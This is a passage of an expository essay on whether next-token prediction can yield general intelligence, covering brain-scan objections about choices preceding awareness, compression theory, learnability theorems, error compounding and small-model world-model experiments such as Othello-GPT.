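# Next-token prediction as a basis for general intelligence, and the objection from brain activity that precedes conscious choice

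## What next-token prediction is and what the brain-scan objection claims

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train a large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Systems built this way answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, but people disagree about whether next-token prediction is enough to produce general intelligence.

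One objection comes from neuroscience. In 2008, researchers in Germany reported that they could use brain scans to predict, more accurately than chance, whether a person would press a left or right button, seconds before the person felt they had decided. If choices form before people are aware of them, human thought seems to work quite differently from a machine that produces one word after another. A machine that learns only from people's words may then be learning from the results of thought rather than the process behind them. The finding can also be used to defend next-token prediction. If conscious deliberation doesn't produce people's choices, the complaint that a machine "only predicts tokens" is weaker.

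### Tokens, training and generation

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. "Unhappiness" might be split into "un", "happi" and "ness". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Tokens can also represent sound. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, describes how his team used a neural network to turn recorded sound into tokens. They then trained a model called AudioLM to predict those tokens, using the equivalent of about seven years of speech from YouTube.

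In a training step, the model takes the tokens up to some point in a real text and produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The training program then computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for a probability of one half, and one bit more for each further halving. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

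Suppose the text is "The kettle boiled", with one token per word, and the model gives the true tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Log loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| boiled | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Whole text | 0.1 | 3.32 |

The probabilities multiply (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1) and the losses add up to 3.32 bits, which is also minus the logarithm of 0.1. So lowering the total loss, token by token, is the same thing as raising the probability of the text as a whole. The general rule is the chain rule of probability:

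$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each $x_t$ is a token, and the bar means "given".

The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over texts, whatever produced the texts. A writer might toss a coin and then write either "left left left" or "right right right", depending on the result. The coin settles the whole text before the first word is written, but a next-token predictor can still match the distribution of texts exactly. It gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each in the first position, then gives probability 1 to repeating the same word. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states the general result that, for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor yields the same distribution when sampled one token at a time, provided it has enough context, memory and computing power. The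 paper is mostly about the separate question of whether training will find such a predictor.

The term "next-token prediction" refers to two different procedures. During training, the model always continues from the true text, which is called teacher forcing. If the true text begins "The kettle", the model makes its next prediction from those words even if it gave "kettle" a tiny probability. When the trained model writes, there is no true text to continue from, so a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. In this procedure, called autoregressive generation, an unlucky early draw stays in the input for every later prediction.

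Developers train current systems further after pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained does little except continue its input in a likely way. When Agüera y Arcas asked AudioLM at that stage what its favourite sport was, the three replies he generated (baseball, football and basketball) were all in children's voices. He explained that people rarely ask adults this question, so the likely answer is in a child's voice.

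Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. It usually includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer or a reply that human raters prefer, instead of for matching a given text. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is now often false to say these systems are trained only to predict the next token, though they add that pretraining still accounted for the vast majority of data and computation when they wrote. A model that has gone through post-training still produces its text one token at a time. The term "next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes how such a model writes but leaves out part of how it learned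 to write that way, and much of the argument about these systems confuses the two.

### What "enough for general intelligence" can mean

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Under this definition, whether prediction is enough for general intelligence is an open factual question. Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever material does the predicting, according to an introduction from Poggio Lab at MIT to an interview with him. If intelligence is defined that way, the claim that prediction is enough is close to true by definition.

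"Sufficient" is ambiguous too, and people who seem to disagree about next-token prediction are sometimes defending and attacking different claims.

The weakest claim is sufficiency in principle, which means that some possible next-token predictor would show general intelligence when run autoregressively. The claim doesn't depend on any particular training data or on anyone being able to find that predictor.

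Sufficiency by training on real data is the much stronger claim that general intelligence will result if developers train a model they can build on text they can collect, using only log loss as the training signal. The claim could fail because the text lacks something necessary, because the model is too small, or because training finds a shortcut that lowers the loss without producing the intended ability. The blurb on Penguin Random House's page for *What Is Intelligence?* comes close to this claim in remarking that a large network that predicts next words "seems to produce a system with general intelligence".

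Another claim is that next-token prediction is sufficient as a base for further training, meaning that pretraining gives a model enough for post-training to make it generally intelligent. This claim is the closest to what AI companies do.

The three claims can be ordered by strength. If training on real data is enough by itself, it is also enough as a base. If pretraining plus post-training yields a generally intelligent system that writes token by token, then such a system can exist, so sufficiency in principle holds too. The reverse implications do not hold, so an objection can refute sufficiency by training on real data without refuting either weaker claim. A very capable chatbot is direct evidence for sufficiency as a base, but much weaker evidence about what pretraining would have achieved alone.

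### Reading a choice from a brain or from a model

The brain evidence comes mainly from two instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in blood. When neurons in a region become more active, extra blood flows there over the next few seconds, so the signal is delayed and spread out over time, but researchers can locate it to within a few millimetres. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* calls the results "coarse, colorful snapshots of the brain in action". Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the summed electrical activity of very large numbers of neurons. Its timing is accurate to a few thousandths of a second, but it gives only a rough idea of where the activity came from.

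The older finding comes from EEG. The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of the urge. This reported decision time depends on the participant's own judgement. Libet found that a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began before the reported time.

In the fMRI studies, researchers predict choices from brain activity using a decoder, which is a statistical classifier. A participant in the scanner makes the same kind of arbitrary choice many times, with no reason to prefer one option. Researchers train the classifier on the activity patterns from some of the trials, each paired with the choice that followed, and it learns which patterns tend to come before "left" and which before "right". They then test it on the remaining trials.

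The score has to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach, which is 50% for two equally common options. Suppose a decoder gets 60% right. If the test had 100 trials, a guesser would do as well or better about 3% of the time, so the result probably reflects a real signal, even though the decoder was wrong on 40 trials. With only 20 trials, a guesser would do as well or better about a quarter of the time.

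Fifty percent may also be too low a baseline, because people are bad at behaving randomly and a program could exploit that without any brain data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that researchers compare fMRI prediction with an algorithm that uses only the person's previous button presses.

A probe is the same kind of classifier applied to a language model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers at each token, and researchers can record these numbers exactly, which nobody can do for a brain. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine, or do without one. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the recorded numbers. The probe computes

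$$\hat{y}=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights fitted to the training examples, and it predicts a tool call when $\hat{y}$ is at least 0.5. For testing, they split the examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly picked "tool" example a higher value than a randomly picked "no tool" example. Chance performance is 0.5 even when one answer is more common than the other. But if accuracy were the measure and 57% of examples were tool calls, a probe that always predicted "tool" would score 57% without having learned anything.

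### Words come too late

The brain-scan objection does not seem to have a canonical published statement. It has at least three versions, all reconstructions, though similar arguments to each have appeared in print. All three concern intelligence. Whether AI systems are conscious is a separate dispute, but it draws on some of the same psychology. For example, The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* uses research on unconscious processing in people to interpret what chatbots do.

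The version about late words is an argument about data:

1. A person's choice takes shape in brain activity before the person is aware of it.
2. People can put into words only what they are aware of, so what they write about a choice is an after-the-fact report.
3. A model trained on text learns to produce such reports.
4. The process that made the choice is missing from the text, so the model does not learn it.

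If general intelligence depends on the brain process missing from text, then training on text will not produce it. The objection therefore disputes the claim that training on real data is sufficient for general intelligence. It would apply equally to a machine that learned from the same text a paragraph at a time, so it does not depend on predicting one token at a time. It also does not refute the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient in principle, since the chain rule of probability applies to recordings of brain activity as well as to prose.

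Agüera y Arcas, who supports next-token prediction, comes close to granting the premise about words. He argues that a large enough body of text contains what a model needs to predict human responses, because people talk about everything they perceive, think and feel, "or at least, everything accessible to the interpreter". In research on split-brain patients, the interpreter is the system in the left hemisphere that puts a person's behaviour into words. He mentions the limit to what the interpreter can access only in passing and bases no objection on it. A Scientific American article on how models imitate human judgement reaches a conclusion similar to that of the late-words version. It argues that a model which produces "if-then" reasoning is reproducing patterns in what people have said or written, without deliberating. Its evidence comes from comparing models' answers with people's, not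 from brain recordings.

### The brain commits in advance

A second version of the objection is about procedure. *Unconscious decisions in the brain* (Max Planck Society, 2008), the institute's account of the fMRI study, reports that activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice up to seven seconds before participants felt they had made it. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, seven seconds is about seventeen words. The argument is that a token predictor settles one token at a time and never has anything settled seventeen words ahead. It concludes that human thought isn't token prediction, and that a system that does only token prediction lacks something human intelligence has.

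A similar published argument does not involve brain scans. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that a next-token predictor is only a gifted improviser, whereas people imagine plans, revise them and backtrack before acting. They trace this informal criticism to the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Sébastien Bubeck, among others, and try to make it precise. The planning they describe is deliberate and presumably conscious, but the brain-scan objection is about preparation that the person is unaware of, before a choice that needs little planning.

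Nobody disputes that a model settles its output one token at a time, but the objection needs the stronger claim that nothing inside the model fixes a later choice before the tokens that express it. The first claim doesn't imply the second. A predictor that matches the coin-tossing writer's output might or might not contain an equivalent of the early coin toss, and its output would look the same either way.

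### The argument in reverse

The remaining version uses the brain evidence to defend language models against the familiar dismissal that a model "only predicts tokens". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) states the dismissal before setting it aside, saying that patterns in a model's output should surprise nobody because the model produces only statistically plausible continuations. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) presents the parrot form, in which a model produces strings that people can interpret but doesn't know what they mean. That paper replies that the reduction has no natural stopping point, since one could equally say that a model only does linear algebra. Anyone who thinks "next-token predictor" tells us more than "number cruncher" therefore has reason to move to a still higher level of description.

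The dismissal relies heavily on a contrast with people, who are supposed to deliberate and then act on the result. The reverse argument disputes this description of people. In BBC Science Focus' *How the experiment that nearly killed free will is still haunting neuroscience*, the cognitive neuroscientist Marcel Brass sums up the usual reading of Libet's work as showing that unconscious processes "precede and determine our intentional actions". Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* reports that many observers took such findings to debunk the intuitive idea of free will, and raises the possibility that people are "merely puppets" of neural processes. An essay from the Society of Catholic Scientists quotes the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who held that conscious will has as much to do with action as turn signals have to do with a car's movement. Wegner did not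 base this on Libet's experiment, though he cited it as consistent with his view. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* notes that most such claims against free will rest on predicting choices from brain activity that precedes awareness.

If all of that is true, human deliberation seems to describe choices made elsewhere in the brain rather than cause them. Critics could then no longer argue that people differ from language models because people's reasoning causes their actions. This would remove one reason to doubt that next-token prediction is sufficient for general intelligence, but it wouldn't show that it is sufficient.

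Several authors defend the parity between people and models on other grounds. Hussain and colleagues write that anyone who reduces a language model to its training objective must explain why the same reduction should not apply to humans, whom evolution shaped to be, they joke, "just next-child producers". Scott Alexander makes the fullest case in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. He argues that a person is a predictor of the next sense-datum at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, and that both are doing arithmetic at the level where we would ordinarily say the person is. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further and holds that humans also generate language token by token. These arguments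 rest on evolution, learning and the statistics of language, not on the timing of brain activity.

The blog Two Minds Theory (2026) discusses AI alongside the neuroscience of free will, and considers the argument that if AI is a deterministic input-output system, perhaps the brain is one too. Its author thinks this is probably not the strongest challenge to free will, and offers the easy reply that AI seems to handle language quite differently than people do.

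## Mathematical arguments about what predicting text can achieve

The mathematical case for next-token prediction starts from data compression. Lowering a predictor's log loss provably makes it a better compressor. Some researchers add that a system can only compress text very well if it models the people and events that produced the text. This second claim is an argument about what training rewards rather than a theorem, and it is much easier to dispute.

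### Better prediction is better compression

A lossless compressor converts a text into a shorter string of bits from which a program can recover the text exactly. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any next-token predictor into such a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the predictor gives them. It keeps the part for the token that actually occurs, divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this until the end of the text.

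In the earlier example, "The kettle boiled", the tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. If the true token always gets the leftmost part, the interval shrinks from 0–1 to 0–0.5, then to 0–0.125, then to 0–0.1. Its final width, 0.1, is the probability of the whole text. The encoder only has to send enough bits to identify that interval, and 0000 is enough here because every binary fraction that begins 0.0000 lies between 0 and 0.0625. A decoder with the same predictor repeats the divisions and recovers each token by checking which part the encoded number falls into.

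Picking out an interval of width $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits, which is the text's total log loss. In this case the log loss is 3.32 bits, and the encoder sent 4. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact length, which exceeds the log loss by at most two bits, however long the text is. So lowering a model's log loss on a text also shortens the file that the model could compress it to.

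Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length shorter than the entropy of the source. The entropy is also the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Any other predictor has a higher average loss, and the excess measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities of text. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for that situation. It mixes the predictions of every possible program and gives a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so short programs count for more. Since the mixture contains every program, the probability it gives to a text $x$ is at least $2^{-\ell(q)}q(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

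$$-\log_2 S(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

where $S(x)$ is the probability from the mixture. Suppose the best possible predictor of some source is a program of 10,000 bits. Solomonoff's predictor then loses at most 10,000 bits to it over the entire text, even if the text runs to trillions of tokens. The inequality covers any predictor that someone could program, including one that simulates a chemist writing up an experiment, if such a program can exist.

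No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so it shows what ideal prediction would achieve rather than how to achieve it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a theory of general intelligence on it, but had to add a rule for choosing actions because a predictor alone has no goal. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces how the idea became a test of intelligence. Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a benchmark in 1999, and Hutter set up a prize for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia in 2006.

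Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, tested the idea on real language models. They combined an arithmetic coder with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, and used it to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size. It compressed the images to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and the speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its abstract gives lower ones for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) A much smaller network that the team trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but made the images and speech more than twice as large. Something in the larger model's training on text therefore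 carried over to data that was not text.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. Decompressing the data also requires Chinchilla, whose parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Counting them makes the compressed Wikipedia sample about 140 times larger than the original. This is a very poor result by Solomonoff's measure, which includes the length of the program, although the model's size would matter less as the amount of data grew.

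The equivalence also applies to programs that nobody would call intelligent. Delétang and colleagues used it to turn the ordinary file compressor gzip into a next-symbol predictor, and its continuations of images were mostly noise. They note that a good compression rate does not strongly guarantee good generated output. The theorem therefore gives a common scale for gzip, Chinchilla and Solomonoff's ideal, but a separate argument is needed to show whether general intelligence lies somewhere on that scale.

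### From compressing text to modelling its causes

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to" it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce the statistical patterns in their writing, he argued, so a network has to work out what it is about people that creates those patterns to predict their words well enough. A few months later, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he tried to use compression to give a rigorous account of learning without labelled examples, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*.

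The argument depends heavily on "well enough". Suppose a training text contains the line "347 × 28 = 9716", with one token per digit. A predictor that cannot multiply and gives each digit a probability of one tenth has a loss of $4\times\log_2 10$, or about 13.3 bits, on the answer, while one that can multiply has almost no loss. Knowing which words tend to occur together cannot close that gap.

A predictor can learn partial methods of multiplication before it learns the full one. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the factors (7 × 8 = 56, so it is 6), and rounding to 300 × 30 suggests an answer in the 9,000s. A predictor that used only these two methods would have a log loss of perhaps 7 or 8 bits. Because partial methods reduce log loss, they may help training find the full method, or training may get stuck on them.

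Suppose a line like this occurs once per million tokens. Learning to multiply then reduces the average loss by about 0.000013 bits per token. If commas make up 4% of tokens, and predicting punctuation slightly better saves a hundredth of a bit on each comma, the average loss falls by 0.0004 bits per token, about thirty times as much. A network with limited parameters and training will therefore reduce its loss much faster by getting better at predicting commas.

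An ideal compressor would still learn to multiply. If a multiplication program takes 4,000 bits to write down (a guess, but such programs are short), it saves more bits than it takes up after about 300 such lines, or 300 million tokens at the assumed rate. Memorising the answers for every three-digit number times every two-digit number would take about a million bits. Over a large enough text, the short general method therefore beats both guessing and memorising, and this is the sound core of Sutskever's argument. But developers train networks by adjusting parameters step by step, not by searching for the shortest program, and compression theory doesn't guarantee that this process will find the multiplication program, even when the program would save bits.

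In the same interview, Sutskever said that next-token prediction would go very far, but that general intelligence would "quite likely" take a somewhat different form, probably one that combined that approach with older ideas.

### What a very simple predictor can compute

Multiplication is much easier to predict if the text includes the intermediate steps. To calculate 347 × 28, a person might write that 347 × 20 = 6940 and 347 × 8 = 2776, and then add the two. Each line follows from earlier lines by a small step, so a predictor never has to produce the answer all at once. A group of theorems generalizes this observation to what next-token predictors can learn.

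*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which are about the simplest possible. A linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses the next token according to the total. Such predictors are weak on their own. For example, they can't tell whether a pair of bits, $a$ and $b$, contains an odd number of ones. They can if they first write an extra token $c$, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Choosing $c$ is a linear task because it only requires checking whether $a+b$ reaches 2. The answer is then linear too, since it is 1 exactly when $a+b-2c$ is at least 1.

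Malach's theorem extends this method to everything a computer can do in a reasonable time. A circuit of threshold gates can perform any such computation, where each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. If a text lists the gates' outputs in order, each output can be computed from a weighted sum of earlier tokens. A linear next-token predictor can therefore learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given suitable training texts.

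Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a problem requires its "length complexity." One example is the task of deciding whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Standard training methods need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn this from inputs and answers alone. A linear predictor can learn it efficiently if the training data also includes the right intermediate tokens, and the number of these tokens grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

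He also trained a simple network, without the attention mechanism that modern language models rely on, to multiply four-digit numbers from texts that spelled out the multiplication algorithm. It got 96.9% of unseen problems exactly right. In another team's test at the time, GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got 5.3%. The comparison is little evidence about today's language models, but it shows how much the written steps contributed.

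Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) point out in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that Malach's construction allows a different linear predictor at each position in the output, whereas a real language model applies the same parameters at every step. They remove this discrepancy by using a single artificial neuron, which computes one weighted sum and applies one simple function to it. A program applies this neuron repeatedly to its own output.

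Each of the neuron's weights applies to a fixed distance, with one weight for the latest token, another for the token before that, and so on. If three gates write their outputs at steps 1, 2 and 3, the connections from gate 1 to gate 2 and from gate 2 to gate 3 both span a distance of one, so they would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates out and writing zeros in between. For example, four gates at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 are separated by distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no repeats, so every connection gets its own weight. A set of numbers with this property is called a Sidon set. With this spacing, a circuit with $s$ gates needs a number of steps proportional to $s^2$. The neuron also needs its input in a special layout, but the layout is the same for all circuits of a given size and is quick to compute.

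The existence of such a neuron supports the view that next-token prediction is, in principle, sufficient for general intelligence. According to Malach, if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, then a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do so from appropriate data. The theorem does not establish whether such a program exists.

Appropriate data is the harder condition to meet. Malach's training texts come from simulating the computation that the predictor is supposed to learn. To make such texts for general intelligence, someone would already need a generally intelligent program and a complete record of its intermediate steps. Magen and colleagues prove that a standard optimisation method finds suitable weights efficiently when given complete traces. They also prove that no efficient method can learn all such neurons from only inputs and final answers, assuming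 that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which modern cryptography relies). The proof leaves open whether particular functions can be learned efficiently without their intermediate steps.

They demonstrated the favourable case with a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. They recorded its internal activity on 4,000 images and trained a single neuron on the recordings. The neuron's output matched the network's on about 99.5% of test images, so it must have reproduced most of the network's mistakes.

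Text written by people lies between complete traces and bare answers. It contains proofs, worked solutions and arguments in comment threads, but also many conclusions with no record of how the writer reached them. The version of the brain-scan objection in which words come too late amounts to the claim that nobody could have written down some of these missing steps. The theorems show that missing steps can make learning infeasible, but not how many steps a learner can do without or whether it can find its own substitutes.

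### Whether errors compound

Even a predictor that has learned the right steps has to carry them out in sequence, without the true text to lean on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that this dooms autoregressive models. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), preserves his wording. Let $e$ be the probability that any generated token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

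$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$, 37% of 100-token outputs are free of error, but only 0.004% of 1,000-token outputs are. LeCun said better training can make $e$ smaller but can't get rid of the problem. Cutting $e$ to a tenth only lets outputs be ten times longer for the same chance of being free of error. He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, when he described such models as "doomed" in his slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brown University (2026) summarises his wider case against language models as the view that they are essentially a dead end.

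The algebra in the exponential error-compounding argument is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the argument's assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption.

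A model's ability to recover from mistakes matters more. Suppose it writes that 347 × 28 is 9616, then adds the partial products again, gets 9716, and corrects its answer. The probability of a wrong final answer rose with the mistake and fell with the correction, so error doesn't simply grow with length. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* makes this point about correcting mistakes in written-out reasoning generally.

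LeCun could answer that an output that ends up correct never left the tree of correct answers. That is consistent with his definition, but $e$ then measures the rate of errors the model never repairs, rather than the rate of all errors, which may well be 1%. Nobody can work out the rate of unrepaired errors from how often individual tokens are wrong. The formula then gives no particular reason for pessimism. If unrepaired errors occur once in 100,000 tokens, about 90% of 10,000-token outputs are correct.

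*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption of a constant error rate. It cites measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and proposes that nearly all serious errors happen at these key tokens. The table compares LeCun's formula with this proposal and with a simple model of recovery, using illustrative error rates.

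| Assumption | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% error at every token, no recovery | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1% error at the 9% of tokens that are key, none elsewhere | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Same, but the number of key tokens grows as the square root of length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| 1% error at every token, 10% chance of recovery at each later token | 91% | 91% | 91% |

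If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, having fewer of them slows the exponential decay but doesn't prevent it. The argument by Arbuzov and colleagues therefore requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis, and they say their curves are argued from supporting evidence rather than fitted to data.

Some of that evidence is weaker than they suggest. When a model solves the same school maths problem several times and a program takes the most common answer, accuracy rises by as much as 17.9 percentage points. They think uniform errors could not explain this gain, but uniform errors could. If 30% of attempts are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common.

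Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't necessarily improve the model's predicted accuracy, because an error that stays in the input can make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this case qualitatively, with an error rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. The result is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, but the paper does not fit the sketch to any model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the compounding argument, but only by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

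Malach's theorem allows for compounding errors by requiring greater accuracy at each step. For a chain of 1,000 steps to fail no more than 5% of the time, his proof requires an error of at most 0.005% per step. Longer chains therefore need more training examples, but they remain possible. Whether real systems repair their errors faster than they make them is an empirical question. Miranda proposes to test it by fitting both kinds of model to success rates at different lengths, but reports no results yet. The compounding argument concerns errors made during generation, so it does not cover failures of training itself, such as those Bachmann and Nagarajan found on a planning task.

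### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Another objection is that even if training worked perfectly, the model would be limited to human ability, because a model that learns to match text written by people can apparently do no better than write like them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He asks the reader to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A writer can easily produce an entry by multiplying 89 and 97 and putting down "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only "8633" has to factor it to know what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, a person with a simple program can still write the list, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the products on an ordinary computer.

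Less artificial cases work the same way. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the researchers may not have been able to predict. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives another example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing a new disease write down case histories without understanding them. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but to predict it reliably from the earlier text, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

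So a model that predicted text as well as the best human could still lower its log loss, which refutes the objection as a claim about the training objective. Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being an actual human. Several commenters on his post objected that this doesn't follow. They argued that people could always do human tasks better too, and that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky accepted the narrower reading, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

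How strongly it rewards that improvement depends, as with multiplication, on how often the relevant text appears. Lists of numbers with their prime factors are rare, and so are passages where the next word depends on an undiscovered fact about a disease. Yudkowsky himself mentions another obstacle, which is that people may spend hours or days on a text, but a model has to predict each token of it within a fixed number of layers (he supposes about 200). He presents this as a measure of how demanding the task is. It is equally a reason to expect that a model will fail at the most demanding parts and use a simpler approximation, particularly where writers left out their working.

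A model's writing can also show less ability than the model has. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who can predict the mistakes of the person she plays. She makes those mistakes in the role, although she is less error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that had identified the disease would still write confused notes if it simply continued a confused doctor's notes.

When Patel raised the human-ceiling objection, Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would extrapolate from data about ordinary people. He offered no proof that this works, and in another interview in November 2025 the two discussed why people generalise better than models do. If a model has learned more than the people who wrote its training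 text knew, bringing that knowledge out takes a well-chosen prompt or post-training, not just plain continuation. Sutskever's reply therefore supports next-token prediction as a base for further training more than it supports next-token prediction alone.

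## Training experiments on small models

The mathematical arguments don't show whether training finds the process that produced a text. Nobody can check this directly for text from the web, because nobody has a full description of what produced it. In a small training experiment, the researcher chooses the process, such as the rules of a game or a law of physics, and generates texts from it. After training a model on those texts, the researcher can compare what the model learned with the chosen process. Researchers call a model's internal representation of such a process a world model. It has to track the situation the text describes and how that situation changes.

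Most of these experiments use a transformer with between one million and a hundred million parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network used in current language models.

### Models that recovered the hidden process

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the best-known early example, Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flipping each other's discs. Othello-GPT trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to continue games with legal moves. Probes could read the position on the board from the model's internal activity. In some situations, changing that activity to represent a different position changed the moves the model produced.

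Non-linear probes worked better than linear ones in that study, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Converting one representation to the other requires combining a disc's owner with whether the move number is odd or even, which no linear probe can do. Linear probes could read the board when its squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty". The result has held up in larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board.

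Causal knowledge is a harder test. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a neural network trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations, not what would happen if somebody intervened. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with causal models of four variables. Each variable equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of the variables before it, plus a little noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different models.

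The experiment used two kinds of text about these causal models, both written in an invented language. A data text identifies a causal model by a code, states an intervention (such as setting the third variable to −1.5) and lists the noisy values that result. An inference text gives some observations and an intervention, then states the correct counterfactual answer, which is what the variables would have been under that intervention. For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer's training included only data texts.

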